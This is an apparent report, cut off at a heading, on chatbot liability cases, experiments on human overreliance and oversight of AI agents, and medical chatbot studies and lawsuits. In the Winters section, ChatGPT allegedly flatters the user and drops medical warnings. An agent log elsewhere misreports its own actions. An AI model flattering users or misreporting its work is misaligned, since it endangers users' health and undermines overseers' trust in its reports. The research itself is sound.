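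Air Canada relied on that page when it refused the refund, and also suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected both arguments. It held that the airline is responsible for everything on its website, and saw no reason why customers should have to double-check one part of the site against another. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the Hamm ruling as consistent with this decision, and the two as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a company's website.

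OpenAI won a case in which the user had checked ChatGPT's answer. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a website about guns, gave ChatGPT a link to a lawsuit and asked for a summary. ChatGPT first said it could not open the link, but then produced a summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling money from a gun rights group. The lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters. Riehl, who had a copy of the complaint, found within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

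Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) a Georgia court ruled for the company without a trial, on several grounds. The court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as a statement of fact, given ChatGPT's warnings about errors and what Riehl knew, and that Riehl did not believe it. Walters had also failed to show that OpenAI was negligent or that it was at fault under the stricter standard for public figures. He admitted that he had suffered no actual loss.

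### What separates the outcomes

| Case | Who sued | Did a reader believe the answer? | What the claimant had to show | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich, 2026 | Two publishers the answer described | No particular reader; the court asked how an average user would understand it | A credible case, without fault by Google | Interim ban on most of the claims |
| *Moffatt*, 2024 | The user | Yes, and he bought a ticket | Carelessness, reasonable reliance and a loss | Damages |
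| *Walters*, 2025 | A man the answer described | No | A defamatory statement of fact, and fault | Company won |

The argument that the user should have checked was strongest against Moffatt, because he could have checked the answer himself and was the one who lost money. It failed because the airline had supplied both the wrong answer and the right one. A user who ignored a prominent warning about an unfamiliar company's product would probably have a weaker case.

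The publishers could not check the Overviews on users' behalf, because they could not see what Google showed other people and the Overviews varied from one search to the next. A reader who wrongly took the shop for a scam would lose very little by buying a magazine elsewhere, so even a two-minute check was hardly worth the trouble. The publisher would lose the sale and might never learn why. Google's defence therefore leaves checking to users who have little reason to do it, although the publisher bears the loss and has no say in whether they check.

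Walters was also a third party, but the only known reader had a professional reason to check the answer and had the document he needed to do so. The Georgia decision is a much weaker guide to what would happen if a reader believed a false accusation and acted on it. Even then, a victim in Georgia would have to prove fault, and a company could cite its warnings as evidence of care, although those warnings are shown to the reader and not to the person accused.

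A German court can order a company to stop making a false claim even if the company was not careless, but compensation generally requires fault. The Munich injunction therefore does not establish that Google must pay for the harm an Overview causes. The EU's new product liability law makes it easier to get compensation for injuries and damaged property, but it does not cover damage to reputation.

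## When people check and when they simply trust: experiments with logs, explanations and sources

Google and the Hamm court made opposite assumptions about how much people trust a computer's answer. Researchers can test such assumptions by giving people a mix of right and wrong AI outputs and recording which ones they accept.

Overreliance is accepting a wrong output that one could have rejected, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. Overreliance often comes from automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's recommendation instead of finding and weighing evidence oneself. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) traces concern about overreliance to Bainbridge's "ironies of automation". When machines take over routine work, people become supervisors and lose the practice they need to step in when a machine fails.

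Most people say they check at least some of the time. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38 per cent of participants said they always verify a language model's output, 51 per cent selectively and 11 per cent never. Those who didn't check mostly seemed to lack the necessary knowledge. But people who check may still miss errors, and a survey cannot measure how often.

### Reading an agent's log

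An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as visiting several websites and comparing prices. It often logs these steps in words and screenshots so that the user can see how it reached the answer. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well people find errors with such a log. They ran three studies using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that operates a web browser. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company.

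In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could correct it as it worked. One task was to calculate how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes if they visited the Seattle Aquarium four times. Ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them got the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price.

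Participants found the log long and repetitive. Many focused on the final answer, or looked further only if something in it seemed odd. The log could also be wrong. One participant read that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the browser showed two. Another noticed that the agent had not used the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

The second study tested three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps, a written summary linked its statements to screenshots, and a checklist listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants judged finished answers, two-thirds of which were wrong. They correctly judged 9 of 23 wrong answers with the flowchart, 12 with the linked summary and 15 with the checklist, counting "insufficient information" as correct where the researchers considered it a fair verdict. Participants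 also took longest with the checklist, almost nine minutes per answer compared with six and a half for the other displays. Each display came with different questions, which may explain part of the difference.

People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. But a sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried it out properly, and the flowchart displayed the plan more prominently than the details that contained the errors.

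For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into the log and linked each requirement to the steps and screenshots behind it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary log. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web. The counts in the first two rows below are calculated from the paper's percentages and average scores.

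| | Ordinary log | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught, out of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Correct answers accepted, out of 24 | 22 | 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when catching an error (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The detection rate stayed at 54 per cent after the redesign. Accuracy rose only because participants no longer rejected two correct answers. They caught errors about 40 seconds faster, but those who missed an error were more confident than before, and more confident than those who caught one.

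These results are uncertain because there were so few participants. The estimated effect on accuracy is 0.18 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.52 to 0.94, so the redesign could have made people noticeably less accurate or much more accurate. The rise in confidence after a missed error is larger, at 0.85, but its interval starts at 0.01, just above zero.

The checklist may explain the extra confidence. The researchers prepared it by hand from the agent's account, so participants saw a green tick wherever the log wrongly recorded success. The tick looked like an independent check but came from the same source as the error, much like ChatGPT's assurance that the invented case *Carr v. Gateway* was real.

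Dissanayake and colleagues found a similar mismatch between confidence and detection among 36 people who did programming tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's solutions were correct, some failed visibly, and some had a silent defect that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Many had made some effort to check, but some ran generic checks that produced no useful evidence, and others found evidence of the defect and misread it.

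*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) warns that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks. People asked to judge an answer in a study probably look harder than people trying to finish their work, and several of Grunde-McLaughlin's participants said they would not make the same effort in everyday life. But real users may also have reasons to check more carefully, since a family actually buying aquarium passes knows where it lives and would lose its own money.

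### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Researchers once hoped that explanations would reduce overreliance, because a person who saw bad reasoning would reject the conclusion. Most experiments did not find this effect. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed that people weigh the effort of checking against the much easier option of agreeing with the AI. If following an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will do neither and will simply agree. An explanation should reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

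In five studies, 731 people had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

The highlighted route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, although the researchers had expected it to help in the medium ones. It reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide. Written directions such as "left, up, right" described the same kind of route but were harder to follow, and people given them overrelied about as much as people given no explanation. When the researchers coloured the route blue after it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong answer.

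Participants also overrelied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. The highlighted route made checking easier, and the larger bonus meant that an error lost them more money. Participants responded to both, which is hard to explain if overreliance is simply a fixed human weakness.

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve decisions only insofar as they let people verify the answer. Suppose an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace. The reader can confirm the answer from that sentence. In Fok and Weld's film review example, the AI calls the review positive and highlights "wowed" and "engaging", but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. Those highlights show the reader why the AI chose its answer, but not whether it is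 right.

Fok and Weld list 29 experiments and ask whether people and AI together did better than either alone. They did in all five experiments where the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, but not in 21 of the other 24. In the remaining three, the combination did better, but it also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. This pattern fits the theory closely. However, Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and the experiments already had results when they did so. A test in which someone classified the explanations beforehand would be more convincing.

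An explanation may also let people check only part of what they need to know. A valid route proves that a maze has an exit, but a route that goes through a wall does not prove that the maze has no exit. If the question is which exit is nearest, a route to one exit is little help, and Fok and Weld expect people would need the shortest route to every exit. Similarly, in the aquarium task, a screenshot can confirm a price the agent found but not that the agent looked for every relevant discount.

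Later work suggests that making checking easier is not enough. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made the evidence easier to reach, and participants still missed 11 of 24 errors. *VArify* (2026), which presents a tool for checking AI answers about food science, cites a study in which even specialists in knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts) could trust wrong AI outputs too much when they came with helpful-looking diagrams. In the maze experiments, anyone who followed the route could see every error, but a real AI's explanation can be easy to read and still leave out the mistake.

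### Links, summaries and a claim nobody could check

Links are the most familiar kind of supporting evidence. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 people, representative of the adult US population, answers from Google's AI Overviews to questions about topics such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. Some participants saw answers with links and others without. Among those who saw links, Li and Aral randomly varied whether the links were valid or were invented or broken.

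In Li and Aral's experiment, links made people trust the answers more and increased their willingness to share them, and invalid links did so as much as valid ones. The effect was statistically clear for three of the nine questions and was larger among people without a college degree. Participants who saw links clicked more and spent longer on the answers, so the links encouraged some checking. In ordinary searches, however, Pew found that people rarely click the links in a summary. Li and Aral did not test whether people came to believe something false, so their experiment does not show how often broken links mislead people.

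A summary of a large body of research is harder to check than a single answer. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) asked 63 people, mostly researchers and students, to try CoSLR, an AI system that helps produce literature reviews. CoSLR requires a person to approve the search, the choice of papers and the final report. After about 15 minutes, 34.9 per cent of participants reported high trust in its summaries without additional human checking, 30.2 per cent reported low trust, and the rest were neutral.

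A researcher can satisfy each of CoSLR's checkpoints with a single confirmation, so a compulsory checkpoint does not guarantee that anyone reads the papers. But the 34.9 per cent figure measures attitudes, and Islam and colleagues did not observe whether people skipped checks. They also did not assess how good the summaries were, so some of the high trust may have been justified. Participants who expected to save more time also tended to trust the summaries more, but this may only reflect general enthusiasm for AI.

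In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) watched 22 people check an article about the film industry against a data set. Participants could run an automatic AI check, question a chatbot, inspect the data in a table or draw their own charts. The researchers had planted three true claims, two misleading ones and one that the data could not settle.

| Verdicts that matched the researchers' | AI check | Participants |
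|---|---|---|
| True claims | 44 of 45 | 42 of 45 |
| Misleading claims | 12 of 29 | 15 of 29 |
| Unverifiable claim | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The AI check could have returned "unverifiable" for the last claim, but it called the claim either true or misleading every time. Five verdicts are far too few to estimate an error rate. Still, this kind of mistake is particularly harmful because users who see a definite verdict don't learn that they need other evidence. Participants were also less confident when they called a claim unverifiable (4.8 out of 7 on average) than when they called one true (6.6).

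Many participants used charts to check what the AI told them. One found charts too demanding and relied on AI tools instead, despite trusting them less. People who lack the skill to check may therefore rely on an AI without trusting it, and an observer who saw only their behaviour would mistake this reliance for trust.

### Trust, distrust and substitutes

People who cannot check an output may accept it by default, reject it by default, or judge it by more visible features, such as fluent writing, a confident tone, length or a list of links. The experiments provide some evidence of each response, but they rarely distinguish people who could not check from people who chose not to.

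People commonly trust AI by default in studies where researchers plant errors. This trust often develops with experience. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues checked an AI's work at first, then stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Trusting without checking can be sensible. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60 per cent of the time and an AI that is right 99.999 per cent of the time. The person would do better to follow the AI, even though they would occasionally accept an error. The experiments with planted errors make trusting by default look worse than it often is, because their AIs are wrong at least 20 per cent of the time.

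The evidence that people distrust AI by default is weaker. Li and Aral gave people identical text, telling some that an AI had written it and others that it came from an ordinary search. The AI label reduced trust and willingness to share the text. However, the effect on trust was the only main result whose statistical significance changed in a further test. Highlighting the more and less certain parts of an answer also reduced trust, so developers who disclose uncertainty may lose users' trust.

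People can also abandon useful advice after seeing one mistake. A participant in the study by Nguyen-Truong and colleagues stopped using the AI check for the rest of the session after a single wrong verdict. The tool was nearly always right about true claims but wrong about most misleading ones, so the decision was partly sound. Studies of overreliance can easily miss this loss of useful advice because they concentrate on what people do when the AI is wrong.

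Substitutes have the best support, and the evidence is strongest for links, because Li and Aral assigned them at random to thousands of people. In the smaller studies, a reasonable-looking process and a row of ticks seem to have reassured people in the same way. A friendly manner may do so too: *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people agreed more often with a warm chatbot when it was wrong. In the same experiment, 87 per cent of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, yet overreliance persisted, and some people checked an answer by asking the chatbot that had given it.

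The evidence that fluency, confidence and length affect whether people check is weaker. Islam and colleagues suggest that fluent, well-organised text may make people feel less need to check, but they did not test this. None of these experiments varied an answer's length or fluency while keeping its content the same. Li and Aral's highlighting experiment does not settle whether confidence matters, because participants never saw an answer in which the AI was certain about every highlighted part.

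### Making people think first

One remedy is to make people think before they can rely on the AI. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested such designs, which they call cognitive forcing functions. Participants looked at a picture of a meal and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient in 75 per cent of cases. Some people saw its advice and an explanation immediately. Others saw the advice only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

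When the AI chose the wrong ingredient, people who were shown the advice straight away followed it 64 per cent of the time. Forcing reduced this to 48 per cent and raised the share who picked the right ingredient from 8 to 27 per cent. But people who worked without AI got 49 per cent of the same questions right. Forcing therefore recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

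Across all the questions, forcing made almost no difference. People chose the right ingredient 57 per cent of the time with forcing, 56 per cent with AI but no forcing, and 42 per cent with no AI. Since forcing helped when the advice was wrong, it must have lowered accuracy when the advice was right. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that it also made people less likely to follow correct advice. Whether forcing is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong decision is than a missed improvement.

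Users were modestly less satisfied with the forcing designs, which they rated as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They were also slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 compared with 3.78) and trusted them slightly less, but neither difference was statistically significant. People who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong, so a company that chose its design by user ratings alone could end up with one that encourages overreliance.

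Another remedy is to involve people while the agent works. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes PISTA, an agent that divides its work into steps the user can inspect and change. In a test with 16 people, users found errors that a review of the finished spreadsheet would have missed. But this takes up users' time while the agent runs, and most participants in Grunde-McLaughlin's first study wanted to leave the agent alone and do something else.

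## Health advice: users who cannot judge the answer

In most of these experiments, a careful participant could find the error by tracing a route or rereading a screenshot, but someone who asks a chatbot whether a new pain is serious has no similar way to check the answer. As *What's the Difference?* (2026) explains, laypeople are not trained to interpret symptoms, compare possible diagnoses, or judge how reliable an AI's answer is in their own case.

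Waiting to see what happens is a poor check too. Many complaints go away whatever people do about them, so bad advice often looks good. Suppose a chatbot tells 1,000 people with a bad headache to rest, and ten of them need a hospital. The other 990 recover and have good reason to think the chatbot was right. The ten find out too late, and someone still has to connect the harm with the advice. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) notes that nobody is likely to search the patient's chat history after a catastrophe, so such harm may go unreported. Medical advice is therefore close to a credence good, and developers, like users, learn little from its results.

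People could look up what the chatbot tells them, but they seem less likely to do so when they have an AI. *The Decision to Verify* cites a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people with AI access fact-checked their answers to medical questions significantly less, and did worse.

### Good models, poor results

The best evidence on how laypeople use medical chatbots comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study led from the University of Oxford and published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 British adults to imagine having medical problems at home. In one of the ten scenarios, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered.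 Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each scenario, and four others had listed the conditions that might explain it.

Bean and colleagues randomly split participants into four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the fourth used whatever its members would normally use at home, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

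| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant then named one | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the best action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the best action | below 44.2% | below 44.2% | below 44.2% |

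The chatbots did not help people identify relevant conditions or choose the right action. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher in the group without a chatbot. All four groups chose the right action about equally often, in roughly 43 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. They also tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

Part of the problem was that participants gave the models too little information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message left out something important. The participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. A doctor would have asked about other symptoms, because patients often don't know which ones matter. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in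 very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Participants were also bad at choosing among the model's suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were correct. Of the conditions participants listed afterwards, 38.7 per cent were correct, so their judgement had removed very few of the wrong ones. One participant tested the chatbot's suggestions against a symptom they had held back. Another relied on the AI because it "seemed pretty confident".

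A developer could easily miss these problems before release. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with AI-simulated patients, the simulations named a relevant condition 61 per cent of the time, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult. Exam questions were no better a guide, since in several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on questions about the relevant conditions while the people using it scored below 20 per cent.

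The study has two important limits. Its participants were not ill, and people with real symptoms may describe them more fully or be too frightened to think clearly. It also ran from August to October 2024 and used models far weaker than those of late 2026. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but are unsure whether users would benefit.

Tests of newer systems have mostly left out users. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 cases, varied each in 16 ways and asked the service how urgently the patient needed care. In 52 per cent of the emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than needed, including for diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. *Evaluation format, not only model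 capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues in reply that part of the failure comes from how such tests pose their questions. Neither study had human participants, so neither shows whether users would now do better than those in Bean's study.

Medical training does not fully protect people from bad AI advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) examined cases where doctors first answered correctly and the AI then gave them a wrong answer. The doctors kept their own answer 92 per cent of the time when none of the AI's cited sources seemed to support the wrong answer, but only 35 per cent of the time when one did. Wrong answers with a plausible source may also have been more convincing in other ways, so the source may not explain the whole difference. Overall, the doctors were still more accurate with the AI than without it.

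### Accurate and inaccurate answers look alike

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked people to read and judge a single answer, a simpler task than holding a conversation, as Bean's participants had to. The researchers took 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on the website HealthTap and had GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, also answer them. Based on ratings by four doctors, 56 per cent of the AI's answers were of high accuracy and 44 per cent were of low accuracy.

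One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. A doctor on HealthTap said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drain. GPT-3 replied that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. Its answer sounds balanced, and a layperson has no way of knowing that it leaves out the usual cause and the treatment for it.

In the main experiment, 96 people each judged ten answers without knowing who had written them.

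| Answer | Called valid | Trustworthy (1 to 5) | Would follow it (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Participants rejected 13 per cent of the inaccurate AI answers and 5 per cent of the accurate ones. This gives a d′ of about 0.5, where guessing scores zero, which is far below either reviewer in the earlier example. Participants were nearly as willing to follow the inaccurate answers as the accurate ones, and the differences in that column were not statistically significant. They also found the AI's answers easier to understand than the doctors', which may be why they rated the AI's answers so highly.

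The result probably somewhat understates how well people can judge the answers. An answer counted as inaccurate if most of the doctors rated it "maybe", so calling it valid was not always a clear mistake. The doctors who rated the AI's answers also knew that the AI had written them. In a further test, doctors who knew which answers were the AI's rated them lower, while six others who did not know found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's answers and the doctors'. Participants only imagined being the patient, and what people say they would do is a rough guide to what they do.

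### Do warnings help?

Developers can at least have their models warn users who cannot judge an answer. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how often models give such warnings. They put 500 common medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, asking each question three times, and counted the answers that included a disclaimer that the model was not a medical professional.

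The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3 per cent for the 2022 model to 12.4 per cent for the 2023 models, 7.5 per cent for 2024 and 0.97 per cent for 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the share kept falling in every later year. Across all years, disclaimers were rarest in answers about emergencies (4.8 per cent) and the safety of medicines (2.5 per cent), where a mistake can do great harm.

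Sharma and colleagues also tested models on medical images and reported that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6 per cent in 2023 to 1.05 per cent in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their results for individual models. The four models from that year average about 10 per cent, because Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still gave disclaimers often.

The count leaves out advice to see a doctor, which is arguably more useful than a statement that the model is not a doctor. An answer that tells someone with chest pain to go to hospital needs no disclaimer, so the decline does not prove that answers became more dangerous. Sharma and colleagues tested the models through the API, and the public apps may behave differently.

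There is little evidence that disclaimers change what people do. According to *The Transparency Trap* (2026), earlier research found that warnings work only if people notice them, understand them and think they apply to their decision. AI disclaimers tend to fail the last condition because the same words appear under every answer, whatever the risk. The paper also suggests that users may take "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty and trust the answer more. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tests how notices about risk affect trust and confidence in health answers, but its participants read prepared conversations, so it cannot show whether a warning would lead a sick person to see a doctor. Disclaimers also require no action from users, unlike the designs that reduced overreliance in Buçinca's experiment, which made people do something before they saw the advice.

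Most patients also cannot follow a general warning to check the answer without help. ChatGPT's standard notice says that it can make mistakes and tells users to check important information. For a symptom, the only reliable way to check is usually to see a clinician, and many people consult a chatbot to find out whether they need to see one.

### The pastor and the recliner

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 22 July 2026. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) gives his account, and no court has yet decided whether it is true.

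Winters had seen doctors for years and says they largely dismissed his symptoms. In October 2024 he asked ChatGPT why his thigh went numb, and it told him to consult a healthcare provider. He alleges that such reminders became rarer as he used it more and eventually stopped. Sharma and colleagues, who tested only single questions, had suggested studying whether a model's memory of a user reduces its warnings over time.

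In June 2025 Winters had a dizzy spell while preaching. An emergency crew examined him and said he appeared stable. At home he spent most of his time in a recliner. He alleges that ChatGPT told him he was right to rest, diagnosed him with dysautonomia (a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure) and said he had had far too few episodes for his condition to be serious. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, it allegedly called his choice "incredibly brave". On 13 July he nearly died of a pulmonary embolism (blood clots blocking the lungs' arteries), hours after ChatGPT had allegedly told him that tenderness in his groin was nothing dangerous. A hospital doctor wrote that he did not believe Winters had dysautonomia.

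Winters tried to check the advice. He says he repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it was certain he didn't need a doctor, and challenged it when it recommended medication after earlier advising against it. It explained the contradiction away. Asking the same chatbot again is a very weak check, as it was for the invented case *Carr v. Gateway*. The people around him were a better check, since his wife is a registered nurse and he says relatives urged him to get medical care.

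The chat logs record the advice, but proving that it harmed Winters will be harder. His doctors attributed the embolism to lack of movement, which supports his claim that staying in the recliner caused it. They also thought that smaller clots might have caused his earlier symptoms. If so, the clots may have begun before some of the advice, and his stronger argument would be that ChatGPT delayed the diagnosis. He also has to account for the emergency crew's reassurance. In Europe, a new product liability law can ease an injured person's burden of proof.

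### What Winters has to show

Winters brings eight claims. He argues that ChatGPT was a defective product and that OpenAI designed it carelessly and failed to warn him. He also relies on a California statute against practising medicine without a licence. Under the state's rules of evidence, breaking a law meant to protect people like the claimant creates a presumption of carelessness, which OpenAI would have to rebut. Quartz (2026) reports that he also alleges violations of consumer protection and privacy law, and wants the court to award damages and suspend ChatGPT Health.

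To win on failure to warn, Winters must persuade a court that a better warning would have changed what he did, but by his own account he stayed at home while his family and congregation told him to see a doctor. He could argue that he trusted ChatGPT more than them, so a warning from ChatGPT would have carried more weight. The evidence on disclaimers gives little support to the idea that a small notice would have changed his behavior, and rather more to the idea that a chatbot would have done so by refusing to continue until he had called someone.

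That makes the design claim look stronger. Winters says OpenAI could already block requests for copyrighted lyrics and end harmful conversations, and could have done the same when a user described a medical crisis. OpenAI could reply that a chatbot that stops whenever someone mentions dizziness would be useless for most people who ask.

His complaint relies on a second California statute, which bars AI systems from implying that a licensed human is giving the advice. The statute took effect on 1 January 2026, more than five months after the embolism. The complaint's examples also concern ChatGPT's authoritative tone and its use of his medical history, and he knew he was talking to a chatbot.

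CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri as saying that the company did not build ChatGPT to replace medical professionals. According to the complaint, OpenAI's rules used to forbid people to give others medical advice through ChatGPT, and since 29 October 2025 they have also forbidden users to get personalised medical advice from it without a licensed professional's involvement. The change came three months after Winters's embolism and less than three months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which encourages people to upload their medical records. OpenAI says the service supports medical care and does not replace it, but a patient could easily struggle to tell where personalised advice begins.

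David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington, makes similar allegations in a second suit. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (16 October 2026) reports his claim that ChatGPT helped him choose medicines, told him what doses to take and reassured him when he decided to ignore his doctor. He was hospitalised with mental health problems in 2025, soon after he began consulting it, and alleges that the advice broke California law. If his account is right, he could compare the chatbot's opinion with his doctor's and chose the chatbot's, as Dela Torre chose a chatbot's opinion over her lawyer's.

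Both suits are at an early stage and belong to a growing group accusing OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* describes one over a fatal overdose. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes another, brought by parents who say ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping their daughter alive. Courts will have to decide whether software can practise medicine, much as the court in Nippon's case must decide whether it can practise law.

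### When there is no doctor to ask

In a lawsuit, the court compares a chatbot's advice with what a good doctor would have said. Many users have no such doctor, or would have to wait weeks or pay a lot to see one. Without a practical way to have a doctor check the advice, these users will act on unchecked information whether or not they use a chatbot, so it matters how the chatbot compares with an internet search or a guess.

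The best evidence on this comes from Bean's control group, who searched the internet or used their own knowledge. They chose the wrong action more than half the time, just as chatbot users did. The chatbots therefore had no measurable effect on the most important decision, how urgently to seek care, but they made people worse at working out what might be wrong. A ban on medical answers would send users back to sources that were no better at helping Bean's participants decide what to do.

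AI can also catch mistakes that people miss. *Catch the Patient, Not the AI* (2026) cites research in which language models flagged possible diagnostic errors that a patient or even a clinician might have overlooked, and other work suggesting that they can help patients understand their doctors' notes. Bean and colleagues mention a newspaper report that ChatGPT explained a child's chronic pain after 17 doctors had failed to. Such stories are weak evidence, because newspapers rarely report a chatbot's wrong guesses, but they help explain why people whose doctors have dismissed them for years might turn to a chatbot.

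The case for chatbots would be much stronger if users got the results the models achieve alone. When GPT-4o had all the facts, it chose the right action 65 per cent of the time, well above the rate for any group of participants. A chatbot that questioned patients as a doctor does, and gave one clear recommendation instead of several possibilities, might narrow that gap without requiring users to judge anything.

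None of this directly tests the people the argument is about. Bean's participants live in a country with free public healthcare, and the study did not look separately at those who had trouble getting an appointment. A better test would give a chatbot to some people without a doctor and not to others, let the first group ask about their own symptoms, and follow both groups' health for months. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested a chatbot in a primary care clinic, but patients there already have someone who can check its answers.

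## The EU's new product liability law: when the injured person cannot prove the fault

People who sue over a chatbot's medical advice, as Scott Winters has done in California, usually have to prove that the chatbot was faulty and that the fault caused their injury. The chat log records what the chatbot wrote, but the developer holds the evidence of how it trained and tested the system, and few patients could understand that evidence. A new EU law lets courts presume part of what the injured person cannot prove.

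The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), or Directive 2024/2853, replaces a 1985 directive. Both make manufacturers strictly liable, so an injured person must prove that a product was defective but not that the manufacturer was careless. The new rules cover products that first reach the market, or first come into use, after 9 December 2026, and the old ones still apply to earlier products. Developers will probably argue about which rules cover a chatbot they launched years ago, because an update brings a product under the new rules only if it substantially modifies the product.

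A directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must pass by the same date. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) announced a final vote in the German parliament for 8 October, and a press release that week, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), reported that the law had passed. Austria is late, and *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that its government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December. Since a directive does not normally bind private companies by itself, someone in Austria hurt by a new AI product may have to rely mainly on the old law until parliament acts.

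### What the claimant has to prove

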